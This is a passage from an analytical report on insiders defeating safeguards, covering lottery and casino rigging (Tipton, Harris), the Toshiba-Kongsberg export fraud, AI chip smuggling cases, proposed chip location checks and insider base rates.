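Toamasina is the most closely studied case of insiders defeating an algorithmic safeguard. Software applied a precise rule, and the records cover the original system, its repair and the later manipulation of the repaired system. Researchers could examine tens of thousands of decisions and estimate what the manipulation cost, while most of the other cases depend on confessions or on the few people investigators happened to catch.

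GasyNet's software also worked correctly on every declaration it received. The insiders controlled which declarations reached it, so they did not have to corrupt it or predict its output. Similarly, a technician who could run a DNA synthesiser without a proof checker's approval could bypass the checker, even if it had been proved correct.

Tegmark and Omohundro's design is meant to prevent this, since the hardware should do nothing until it has a valid proof. Madagascar's customs system, by contrast, let declarations keep moving through the old channel when notifications over the link to GasyNet stopped. A stricter system would have held each declaration until GasyNet had assigned it, so switching off the notifications would not have helped the brokers. But an ordinary network fault would also have stopped most of the country's imports, and the port manager would soon have asked for a way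 to release them by hand.

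## Altering the certified device: lottery and gaming insiders

The IT staff in Madagascar controlled what reached a sound program without altering it. An insider with enough access can instead change the program and leave honest colleagues to operate it. Some of the best evidence of such changes comes from lotteries and casinos, because outsiders test their devices before use and, in one case, investigators recovered the altered code and ran it again.

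### What a laboratory certifies

Many lotteries have replaced the machine full of numbered balls with a random number generator, a program that picks the winning numbers. A program that follows fixed rules can't create randomness, so it needs an unpredictable starting value, called a seed. Forgrave's *The man who cracked the lottery* describes the generators built by the Multi-State Lottery Association (MUSL), which runs games for more than 30 American states. A Geiger counter measured background radiation, the computer turned the reading into a seed, and a standard algorithm turned the seed into lottery numbers. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so anyone who knows the seed and the algorithm can work out the result.

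A testing laboratory normally examines a gambling device before it goes into use. For slot machines, the laboratory checks that the random number generator's output passes tests of randomness, that every winning combination can occur and that the game pays back the stated percentage, according to Casino Vendors' *Is there proof that slot machines are not rigged?* Regulators may also inspect machines on the casino floor.

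The randomness tests look for patterns, such as a number that comes up too often. *On the unbearable lightness of FIPS 140-2 randomness tests* (Hurley-Smith, Patsakis and Hernandez-Castro, 2020) notes that they form part of the route to certification. They cannot show that the output is unpredictable, because a sequence that looks random to everyone else can still be predictable to the person who chose the seed. Hackaday's *33c3 how can you trust your random numbers* (2017) reports a warning from the security researcher Vladimir Klebanov that any algorithm will pass if its output first goes through a good scrambling function.

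A laboratory also examines one copy of the program at one time. Anyone who later installs or updates the program, or repairs the machine, may be able to make the running code differ from the certified code.

### Eddie Tipton's hidden code

Eddie Tipton worked for MUSL from 2003 to 2015 and was its information security director for the last two years, according to CBS News' *Mastermind Of Lottery Fraud Admits He Rigged Jackpots*. He helped write the software that drew the numbers and the association's security policies, as Courthouse News' *Court Tosses Part of Man's Lottery Fraud Conviction* reports.

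Freymiller (2016), in *Criminal Complaint*, a Wisconsin investigator's sworn statement, describes what analysts found on three of that state's machines. One file differed from the version that MUSL had sent for outside verification. On most days the altered file let the generator work normally. It took over only if three conditions held:

- It was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December, or a day earlier in leap years).
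- The day was a Wednesday or a Saturday.
- The draw took place after 8 p.m.

The program then ignored the radiation reading and built its seeds from facts Tipton could know in advance, such as the machine's name and the range of numbers in the game. Forgrave reports that this cut the possible results in the multistate game Hot Lotto from 10,939,383 to a few hundred. Tipton set a test computer to the date and time of the coming draw, ran the program repeatedly and wrote down the results. His brother Tommy or a friend could then buy tickets for every set of numbers on the list.

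The table combines the draws in Freymiller's statement with a list in Culler (2017), *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand*, a ticket buyer's lawsuit against MUSL.

| Draw | Game | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2005 | Colorado Lotto | Tommy Tipton won $568,990 |
| 29 December 2007 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes collected $783,257 after tax |
| 22 November 2008 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Rigged, but no known win by the group |
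| 27 May 2009 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Rigged, but no known win by the group |
| 29 December 2010 | Wisconsin Megabucks | Rhodes had the winning numbers on his list but did not play them |
| 29 December 2010 | Kansas 2by2 | Tipton bought two winning tickets worth $44,000 |
| 29 December 2010 | Hot Lotto | Tipton bought the jackpot ticket, which the lottery never paid |
| 23 November 2011 | Oklahoma game | An associate won $907,715, apparently before tax |

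Accounts differ on how the altered file got past the auditors. An investigator's affidavit, quoted by ABA Journal, states that the code went in after a security firm had audited the machine, a detail that Schneier (2016) stresses in *Hacking Lottery Machines*. Rhodes told investigators a different story. He said Tipton had boasted of compiling the program on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and of substituting a file with the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. (A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, so that a change in the file will normally change the number.)

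Tipton had many opportunities either way. Wisconsin received its machines in 2004, and MUSL's staff continued to maintain them. Tipton sometimes connected remotely. A lottery IT administrator recalled that Tipton had helped update the software in late 2007, shortly before Rhodes won. Tipton was also in Wisconsin during some of the lottery's twice-yearly security audits.

He later said he did it for the challenge, after a colleague joked in 2005 about him having "secret numbers", according to Newser's *Hijacked Code Let Lottery Fraudster Win $24M* (2018). But he and Rhodes agreed to split the Wisconsin prize equally, so the challenge was probably not his only motive.

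### Why testing the numbers did not help

Suppose a lottery game holds two draws a week, and an insider rigs three draws a year. An auditor reviewing seven years of results would have 728 draws to check, of which 21, or about 3%, were rigged. Each rigged draw would produce an ordinary-looking set of numbers. For example, the Hot Lotto result that Tipton rigged was 3, 12, 16, 26 and 33, with 11 as the extra ball.

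The auditor might count how often each number has come up. In Hot Lotto, which draws five main numbers from 39, a fair generator would pick each number about 93 times in 728 draws. Even if the same number had appeared in all 21 rigged draws, its total would be only about 112. A fair game has a roughly even chance of producing at least one number that frequent. Tipton's seeds varied with the game and the machine, so his draws would not have favoured one number anyway, and the auditor would probably see nothing odd.

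His actual scheme applied to even fewer draws. The three dates seldom fall on the right weekdays. According to the calendar, exactly one draw a year met all the conditions in a twice-weekly game from 2005 to 2011, which is seven of about 730 draws, or about 1%.

Testing the generator directly has a similar problem. A laboratory could run millions of draws on a Tuesday morning without triggering the hidden code, and Tipton had chosen an evening, 29 December 2010, that nobody else had a reason to test. If the laboratory had set the clock to that evening, 50 test draws would probably have exposed the rigging. With only 300 possible results, 50 draws would have a 98% chance of producing at least one repeat. An unrigged Hot Lotto generator would produce a repeat in only about one in 9,000 such tests.

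A laboratory could test every draw date in a year with only about 5,200 test draws, at 50 per date. That would have caught Tipton, but not necessarily a programmer who used a different trigger, such as the size of the jackpot.

### The ticket that exposed him

On 23 December 2010 Tipton bought the winning Hot Lotto ticket at a petrol station in Des Moines, Iowa. Reports of its value differ because the winner could choose between annual payments and a smaller lump sum, and because the estimated total of the annual payments fell after the draw. On the night of the draw, that total was an estimated $16.5 million. The estimate included future interest, and interest rates then fell, as The Gazette's *Will Iowa have the second U.S. lottery jackpot to go unclaimed this* (2011) explains. When lawyers presented the ticket a year later, the total was nearly $14.3 million, according to Boshart (2011),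 in *Valid lotto jackpot ticket surfaces before deadline*. The lump sum stayed at about $10.75 million, so it is a better measure of the ticket's value.

Tipton's job barred him from playing, so he needed somebody else to claim the money. He gave the ticket to Rhodes, and it eventually reached Philip Johnston, a Canadian lawyer. Johnston called the Iowa Lottery in 2011 claiming to be the winner, but he could not describe the clothes the buyer wore in the shop's video. On 29 December, less than two hours before the ticket expired, a local law firm presented it on behalf of a trust. Iowa requires winners to be named publicly, but the trust would not say who had bought the ticket, and it withdrew the claim the following month. An editorial carried by Associated Press (2017) argues that Tipton's crimes might never have been discovered without the disclosure rule.

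The investigation then stalled until October 2014, when the authorities published the video. A hood hid the buyer's face, but several lottery employees recognised Tipton's voice. One worked in Maine, where Tipton had once spent a week on a security audit.

Prosecutors still did not know how he had done it. The computers used for the Iowa draw had been wiped, and MUSL's own audit had found no suspicious change, according to Security Affairs' *Security director hacked lottery*. At his 2015 trial, the prosecutors suggested that he had entered the draw room and installed a program that later deleted itself, and the jury convicted him. Soon afterwards, a caller from Texas asked the lead prosecutor whether he knew that Tipton's brother had also won a lottery, and investigators began looking for other winners among the brothers' friends.

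Wisconsin had kept its retired machines in locked storage. In January 2016 analysts found the hidden code on them, and when they recreated the conditions of the rigged draws, the machines produced the original winning numbers. The theory presented to the jury was therefore probably wrong, although the jury had convicted the right man. If Wisconsin had also wiped its machines, the method might still be unknown.

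The Iowa Supreme Court dismissed the tampering charge in 2017 because the state had not investigated with due diligence (*State v. Tipton*, 2017, Justia). By then Tipton had agreed to plead guilty to the wider scheme, and he was sentenced to up to 25 years. He left prison in July 2022 after about five years (Robinson, 2022, *Man Who Pleaded Guilty In Lottery Rigging Scandal Released After 5 Years*).

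### Ron Harris and the inspection equipment

Unlike Tipton, whose code got past the people who checked his machines, Ron Harris did such checks himself. He was a slot-machine expert at Nevada's Gaming Control Board in the early 1990s and specialised in detecting software and devices made for cheating.

The board's agents connected test equipment to casino machines to check that they were working correctly. Harris altered the equipment so that connecting it also installed a cheating program, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. The machine would then pay a jackpot to anyone who bet coins in a certain sequence. Honest agents could spread the program by doing their jobs, so a more thorough inspection campaign would have infected more machines.

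By late 1994 Harris had also written a program to predict the results of some electronic games without touching the machines. New Jersey's gaming regulators alleged that he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, used confidential software information to do this, according to State of New Jersey's *Reid E. McNeal*. In Las Vegas, the two men won $10,000 at keno, a lottery-like game, in less than five minutes. They then tried for $100,000 in Atlantic City. Officers arrested McNeal at the casino before it paid him, and arrested Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas. Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating in Nevada and received seven years in prison. He also accused other regulators of wrongdoing, but the state attorney general's office found the allegations unsubstantiated, according to Las Vegas Sun's *Public comment inappropriate*.

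A second set of test equipment, kept by people who did not work with Harris, could have revealed the altered slot machines. It would not have helped with keno, because the keno machines were running their approved code. Inspectors need to read the code, so the seed must be unpredictable even to someone who has read all of it.

### Weighted balls and stolen game pieces

A lottery can run without software, but somebody still has to look after the equipment. In 1980 Pennsylvania drew a three-digit number each evening on live television, using ping-pong balls blown about by air. Security at the studio was lax. The Christian Science Monitor's *Most state lotteries are clean, but some corruption is seeping in* describes a lottery official who was there to make sure nobody tampered with the machines and a retired member of the public who attended as a witness.

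The presenter, Nick Perry, persuaded lottery official Edward Plevel to give him access to the equipment. A former art director at the television station made replica balls, according to The Hustle's *The local TV star who rigged the lottery*. The conspirators weighted every ball except the 4s and 6s with latex paint, so only eight of the 1,000 possible results were likely, including 666, the number drawn on 24 April.

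Ticket sales exposed the plot, since 666 is as likely as any other result in a fair draw and was not proof of fraud by itself. The group and people who had heard the rumour had bet heavily on combinations of 4 and 6, and bookmakers also noticed the pattern. Recordings of the draw then showed only the 4 and 6 balls rising, according to the Pennsylvania State Police Museum. The payout was a record $3.5 million, of which a few players claimed $1.8 million. Perry was sentenced to three to seven years in prison and Plevel to two to seven.

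This fraud lasted one evening, and courts convicted Perry and several others within a year. Tipton's lasted far longer, partly because his group placed few bets, in several states, on numbers that nobody else had a reason to choose. Electronic draws also usually take place behind closed doors, according to Public Gaming's *Random chance is the essence of the lottery*, so there may be no recording to show an outsider what went wrong.

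Jerome Jacobson, head of security at the marketing company that ran McDonald's Monopoly promotion, stole the winning game pieces he was supposed to protect. Customers peeled the pieces off food packaging and could win up to $1 million. Jacobson carried the most valuable pieces from the printer to the packaging plants in packets with tamper-evident seals, and an independent auditor travelled with him. Then a supplier sent him a batch of the seals by mistake. This let him open the packets alone in an airport toilet, replace the winning pieces with ordinary ones and reseal the packets with genuine seals.

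Jacobson passed the pieces to relatives, friends and middlemen, who found people to claim the prizes. The thefts lasted from 1989 to 2001 and cost about $24 million. The FBI learned of them from an informant in 2000, tapped telephones during a later promotion and made its first arrests in August 2001. Specialists have shown that many seals can be opened without leaving a trace, but Jacobson did not need that skill because he had spare seals. The auditor's presence was a form of two-person rule, which failed whenever Jacobson and the auditor separated.

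### Who certifies the certifier?

A second inspector does not solve the problem if they rely on the same person or equipment as the first. MUSL wrote the code, sent it for verification, and built and serviced the machines, and Tipton had a part in much of this work. Even a perfect review by an outside laboratory could miss a file that he installed afterwards.

The most direct remedy would have been for someone outside MUSL to copy the program from a working machine and compare it with the certified version. Analysts in Wisconsin did this and found the difference, but only years after the frauds. If Rhodes's account is right, comparing file sizes and checksums would have missed it. Comparing every byte would have revealed it, as would comparing modern cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints designed so that nobody can feasibly make two different files match. The inspector also has to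 calculate the hash on separate equipment, because an altered machine could report the expected hash.

Reproducible builds deal with an earlier step, in which a program called a compiler converts the readable source code that programmers write into the file that the machine runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets an identical file. A laboratory could then compile the source itself instead of watching Tipton do it on camera, and two laboratories could compare their results. If Tipton had substituted a file during compilation, as Rhodes described, their files would not have matched his.

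But if the hidden instructions had been in the source code that the laboratories received, both would have reproduced the fraud, so someone independent must also read the source. Investigators summarised part of Tipton's code in 21 lines, and a careful reader would probably have asked why a program for drawing numbers checked whether it was the 327th day of the year. Bitdefender reports that Tipton's lawyer called the "lack of interest in actually examining the program" alarming. The evidence supports him on this point, although he had an obvious reason to shift the blame.

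Source review is much less reliable against subtle faults. In 2002 the manufacturer IGT released video poker software with errors that nobody had tried to hide. They got past both laboratory testing and source code review and remained for seven years, according to an account published by the NIGC, the US regulator of gambling on tribal land. A small program is easier to read, which favours Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to rely on a proof checker of a few hundred lines. Even so, people would have to confirm that each DNA synthesiser was running that checker and not one with an exception for a certain date or customer.

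Some gambling regulators and lotteries now require more independence. In Ontario, AGCO's *Gaming Device Control Programs* requires a source code review certified by either an accredited laboratory or people not directly involved in developing the device. Those people may still need the supplier's authorisation and can work for the same company, so the requirement is weaker than it first appears. Colorado went further after the Tipton case. According to Kiowa County Press' *Guilty Plea for Stealing Millions from Multi-State Lottery*, it said it had bought its generators from an independent vendor and that two testing laboratories and forensic auditing firms had certified them. Two laboratories should be better than one, provided each obtains the code independently and somebody later checks the machines actually used for the draws.

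## False declarations in export control: from Toshiba-Kongsberg to AI chips

An exporter can often sell a restricted machine by lying about it on a form, without altering the machine itself. Eddie Tipton, by contrast, had to alter the lottery machines to rig a draw.

Governments restrict exports that could strengthen a rival's armed forces, such as AI chips and some factory machines. A company that wants a licence declares what the item is, who will use it and where it will go. Officials compare these answers with lists of restricted goods and destinations, usually before anything leaves the factory. The controls therefore depend on the people who write and check the declarations. A smuggler can bribe a customs inspector, but a convincing false declaration gives even an honest inspector no reason to open the crate.

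Most of the insiders in earlier cases cheated their employers. Staff who lie on an export form may be doing it to win business for the company, so the managers who should stop them may have approved the sale.

### Toshiba Machine's propeller cutters

During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through COCOM, a committee in Paris. COCOM had no treaty behind it and could not punish its members, so each government licensed its own companies. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that in 1987 the US licensing office had 488 officials, while Japan had 34 and Norway had six. According to the National Academies, Japanese officials trusted companies to file truthful applications, and this had worked without major controversy for over three decades.

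According to Wrubel, the affair began with John Walker, whose spy ring told the Soviet Union that the US Navy was tracking its submarines by their propeller noise. The Soviets then looked for machines that could cut smoother, quieter blades. Propeller blades curve in several directions, so they are easier to cut with a tool that can move along or around many axes at once. The Soviets wanted machines with nine axes, but COCOM rules barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc.

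King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) and Wrubel describe five participants:

- Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links, was the buyer.
- Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with a Moscow office, brought the parties together for a fee.
- Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary in which Toshiba Corporation held 50.8%, built four nine-axis milling machines for $17.4 million.
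- C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, brokered the export. Toshiba Machine later admitted using its usual broker so that licensing officials would not become suspicious.
- Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided the machines, along with software for designing propellers.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting two-axis machines for civilian use by an electricity utility in Leningrad. The model named on the application did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but no inspector questioned this. Nor did any inspector notice that the company had shipped a different model, two storeys high and weighing over 220 tonnes. The machines went to a shipyard instead. Kongsberg's representative told Norwegian officials that the controllers were for the simpler model, so anyone comparing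 the two countries' paperwork would have found that the false declarations matched.

Many people had a chance to notice the deception. Over 18 months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union to install the machines, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. Toshiba maintained that few Toshiba Machine employees knew what the equipment could do. But an American law firm that investigated for Toshiba found that the sales "were authorized at the highest level" of Toshiba Machine, The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1987. Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviets four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, under a 1983 deal that disguised them as drilling machines.

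Japanese press reports alleged that a MITI official had given Toshiba Machine a memo explaining how to get around the COCOM rules. If so, an official who was supposed to check the company's declarations was helping to write them, though he may have been careless rather than corrupt.

#### The man in Moscow

Kazuo Kumagai managed Wako Koeki's Moscow office. Japanese officials said that in December 1985 he threatened to reveal the sales unless someone paid him to keep quiet, and that he wrote to COCOM when nobody did. The blackmail claim comes only from the Japanese government, whose inspectors had missed the fraud. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. In one version, the first clue was that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Both accounts may be partly true, and a licensing check did not expose the sales in either one. The public learned of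 the sales only in April 1987, from a Detroit newspaper. By then, Toshiba Machine's managers had reportedly burned incriminating files.

Toshiba Machine's president and three other executives resigned, as did the chairman and president of its parent company, and police arrested two employees. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London estimates that the ban cost the company over $100 million in sales, several times what it had earned from the machines. C. Itoh received a three-month ban on machine-tool exports to the Soviet bloc, while Wako Koeki received only a letter of reprimand. Norway closed Kongsberg Trade and charged its manager with giving false information. Members of the U.S. Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers, and the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported proposals to ban Toshiba's products from the United States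 for two to five years. Congress included sanctions in a 1988 trade law.

Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for such offences from three years to five and promised to increase its licensing staff from 34 to 80. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1988 that officials were screening sensitive applications three times, which at first delayed approvals by months. Officials who reviewed the same false form three times might still have approved it. To catch Toshiba Machine, an official would have had to look up the model or visit the factory.

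#### How much quieter?

American politicians and officials claimed that the sales had done great damage. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away before the sales and from only 10 miles away afterwards. A Pentagon official estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to catch up. Japan disputed the American view. King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion, which is so wide that the estimates are better read as guesses.

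The timing also makes the effect hard to isolate. Only two of the nine-axis machines were in place by December 1983, and the five-axis machines were not all running until late 1984. The Soviets were making other improvements to their submarines in the same years, some of them without Western technology. American officials first thought the nine-axis machines had cut the submarine propellers, then decided that the five-axis machines had, and that the larger machines were for aircraft carriers. The sales probably helped the Soviets make better propellers, but the public evidence cannot establish how much of the quietening they caused.

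### The Supermicro case

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of Nvidia's most advanced chips, which developers use to train and run AI models. Manufacturers build the chips into servers that fit in an ordinary crate. A smuggler can therefore describe the server accurately, name a false buyer in a permitted country, and then send it on to China.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with doing this. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Prosecutors describe Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun as an outside broker, but Reuters describes him as a Supermicro contractor, which would make him an insider too.

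According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use, and the company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants and the company's executives prepared false records to get the orders through Supermicro's internal approval process, and that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. They allege that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

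Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors say the conspirators had filled storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas. The US Department of Commerce carried out its own inspection in December, about seven months after the $510 million in servers had allegedly gone to China. Before that inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly put serial-number labels on some of the same dummies, and the warehouse's cameras filmed them doing it.

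An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels is relying on another declaration. Switching on a random sample of the servers would have been a better check. Even if only 10% of them had been dummies, a sample of 30 would have had a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one. The inspector would have to pick the sample, though, because a complicit warehouse manager could choose only working machines.

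Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes it hard to dispute that a conspiracy existed, but it does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment.

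Fortune (2026) notes that prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself, although the company had broken export rules before. If the indictment is right, the company's compliance staff were trying to check sales that one of its directors was pushing through. Fortune reports that after the arrests, the board hired a law firm and forensic accountants to report to two independent directors. That arrangement is sounder than the one at Trenchant, where Peter Williams oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts.

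### Company insiders and outside brokers

Many of the people in the other American cases never worked for a chip or server maker. Alan Hsu, who owned a trading company in Texas, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says more than $50 million in funding came from China. In related cases, prosecutors allege that workers for Fanyue Gong replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand. They also allege that Benlin Yuan helped organise inspectors for the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China.

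A Taiwanese case comes closer to the report's idea of a corrupt key-holder. In August 2026 prosecutors there charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two former Supermicro employees, over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They called the manager the "key figure" who had authorised the chips' release, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Seventy-four servers allegedly reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and 56 more never left Taiwan. Supermicro says its own cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its former employees.

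Prosecutors said that company staff had to visit any customer who ordered more than eight high-end servers. One group of defendants set up a company in Japan, and exactly eight servers went through that country. This may be a coincidence, but people can evade a fixed threshold by staying within it, as Leonid Smirnov did when he kept his uranium thefts within the laboratory's 3% allowance.

The table separates what defendants have admitted from what prosecutors only allege.

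| People | Position | Status | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and his company | Outside brokers | Pleaded guilty, October 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts |
| Sun | Broker or contractor | Pleaded guilty, October 2026 | Took part in the alleged Supermicro scheme |
| Liaw and Chang | Company insiders | Charged, March 2026; Liaw denies it | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted |
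| Gong and Yuan | Outsiders | Charged, December 2025 | Not published |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Outsiders | Charged, March 2026 | Not published |
| Nine defendants in Taiwan | Three current or former company insiders, six others | Charged, August 2026 | 74 servers |

Zheng, Kelly and English allegedly named Thai companies as the buyers of servers meant for China, according to the Department of Justice.

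#### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

The largest open question concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. In November 2026 the Department of Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which in practice stops them from buying advanced American technology without a licence. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

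On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). His defence is that Nvidia did not know about the smuggling, and one senator has demanded government letters that would show what officials had told the company, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

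Jensen Huang has also admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom the US government has investigated for links to a Chinese spy agency. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) reports that several investigations remain open, and that President Trump said the government had found no evidence that Jensen Huang did anything unlawful. An undisclosed relationship between a supplier's chief executive and a customer's executive is a conflict of interest even if no spy was involved, and a compliance officer would have found it hard to challenge.

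### How many chips the cases involve

Prosecutors mostly describe the smuggled hardware by its value. That value can be roughly converted into a number of chips by assuming that an advanced chip costs $25,000–40,000 on its own and a server with eight chips costs $300,000–500,000. Smugglers may have charged their customers much more.

- Hsu's admitted $160 million would then cover about 4,000–6,400 chips, including some that he only tried to export.
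- The $510 million in the Supermicro indictment would buy about 1,000–1,700 servers, with 8,000–14,000 chips.
- If all $2.5 billion worth of the servers went to China, which prosecutors have not claimed, they would have contained about 40,000–67,000 chips.
- The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would add about 600.

Together, these cases involve somewhere between 13,000 and 74,000 chips. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how many of the servers in the Supermicro case reached China. The total for all smugglers could be far higher, because these figures exclude smugglers who have not been caught and cases that give no amount. Still, the cases show that a few people with the right paperwork can move enough hardware for a large data centre.

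### Proposed location checks

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to give the government a way to verify whether advanced chips have gone where they should not. In November 2026 Congress was still considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The version a House committee passed in March would give the Department of Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

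The bill leaves the method fairly open. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of facilities, statements by companies and location "pings" from the chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips.

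A ping can work by measuring how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, China, which is about 2,600 km away. Network delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. The test fails if someone extracts the key the chip uses to answer, because they could then reply from any computer near the server.

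| False declaration | What a ping would reveal |
|---|---|
| Servers for a Southeast Asian buyer are really going to China | The chips answer too slowly or not at all |
| Dummy servers are the real ones | The dummies cannot answer |
| Advanced chips are generic computer parts | Nothing at the border, though the chips may fail a later check |
| A front company in a permitted country is the true user | Nothing, if the chips stay in that country |

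Location pings would have made the alleged Supermicro scheme much harder, because a relabelled dummy server has no working chip to respond to them. They would not stop a Chinese company from using a data centre in Malaysia over the internet, because they verify a chip's approximate location but not who is renting it. Senator Tim Scott raised reports of such remote access at the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

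The other methods in the bill depend more heavily on people. An executive who lied to get the licence could also lie in a declaration of where the company's chips are. Inspections are better, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" visits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because the alleged conspirators had time to prepare their dummies before the Commerce officer arrived. The department could also satisfy the bill with inspections alone, without requiring pings.

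Even with pings, somebody has to enter each chip's approved location, run the trusted servers and protect the keys. A corrupt employee who changed the approved site from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen would make a smuggled chip pass every check. Somebody also has to decide what to do when a chip stops responding. On an ordinary day, a data centre with 10,000 chips might have 1% of them, or 100, switched off for repair. Officials could not treat each of these as stolen, so they would probably accept the owner's explanation. Anyone authorised to mark a missing chip as "under repair" could then override the check.

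## How often insiders are compromised

A large data centre might have a dozen people who can mark a missing chip as "under repair". How serious a weakness this is depends on the base rate, which is the share of insiders in a given role who are compromised in a given period, usually a year. We can't estimate the base rate from famous cases, because investigators and reporters describe the employees who gave in and seldom count the ones who didn't. But some employers and governments publish how many insiders they caught, and we can make rough estimates from those counts.

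### Three different rates

People who want to know the base rate often get a figure for something else, usually the share of breaches that involved an insider. The two can be very far apart. Suppose 1,000 sites each employ 100 people and store something worth stealing. In an average year, 20 of the 100,000 employees help to steal it, each at a different site, and no outsider manages a theft alone. Then:

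- The share of insiders compromised in a year is 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%.
- The share of thefts that involve an insider is 20 in 20, or 100%.
- The share of sites that an insider robs at least once in 20 years is about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰), because each site has a 2% chance of a theft each year.

Insiders are this industry's whole security problem, even though 99.98% of its staff are honest in any given year. Bunn and Sagan found that insiders took part in every nuclear theft with known circumstances, which suggests that outsiders rarely succeed alone. But this is a share of thefts, and it could be true even if only one nuclear worker in a million ever stole anything.

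### Detected cases per 100,000 staff

The table gives the annual rate of detected cases for four workforces. The counts cover different things, so the last column can't be used to rank the workforces.

| Group and period | What the count covers | Cases a year | Staff | Cases per 100,000 staff a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison and probation staff, England and Wales, 2024–25 | Dismissals for all misconduct | 405 | 68,911 | 588 |
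| Prison officers, England and Wales, 2023 | Recorded cases of bringing in drugs | 21 | About 23,800 | Up to 88 |
| Prison officers, England and Wales, 2025 | Convictions over relationships with prisoners | 15 | About 23,800 | 63 |
| Georgia prison staff, 2018–2023 | Arrests over contraband | About 65 | 8,000–10,000 (assumed) | 650–820 |
| US border agency staff, 2005–2012 | Arrests and indictments for corruption | 18 | About 53,000 | 34 |
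| US border agency staff, 2021–2022 | Arrests for corruption | 6 | About 64,000 | 9 |
| People with US security clearances, 1990–2015 | Known spies, by the year they began | 2.6 | 3–5 million (assumed) | 0.05–0.09 |

#### England and Wales

The 405 dismissals were up from 287 the year before, according to Inside Time's *More prison staff appear in court as 1,000 staff have been disciplined*. The headcount comes from the official statistics in HMPPS's *HM Prison and Probation Service annual staff equalities report* (2025), which exclude staff at privately run prisons such as Five Wells.

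It is unclear how many of the 405 were corrupt. According to Parallel Parliament's *Prisons*, the government said in reply to a parliamentary question that it could not extract the outcomes of misconduct cases without disproportionate cost. A breakdown by type of misconduct would not show the number either, because it would omit many of the most serious cases. The service dismisses employees convicted in court without recording a type.

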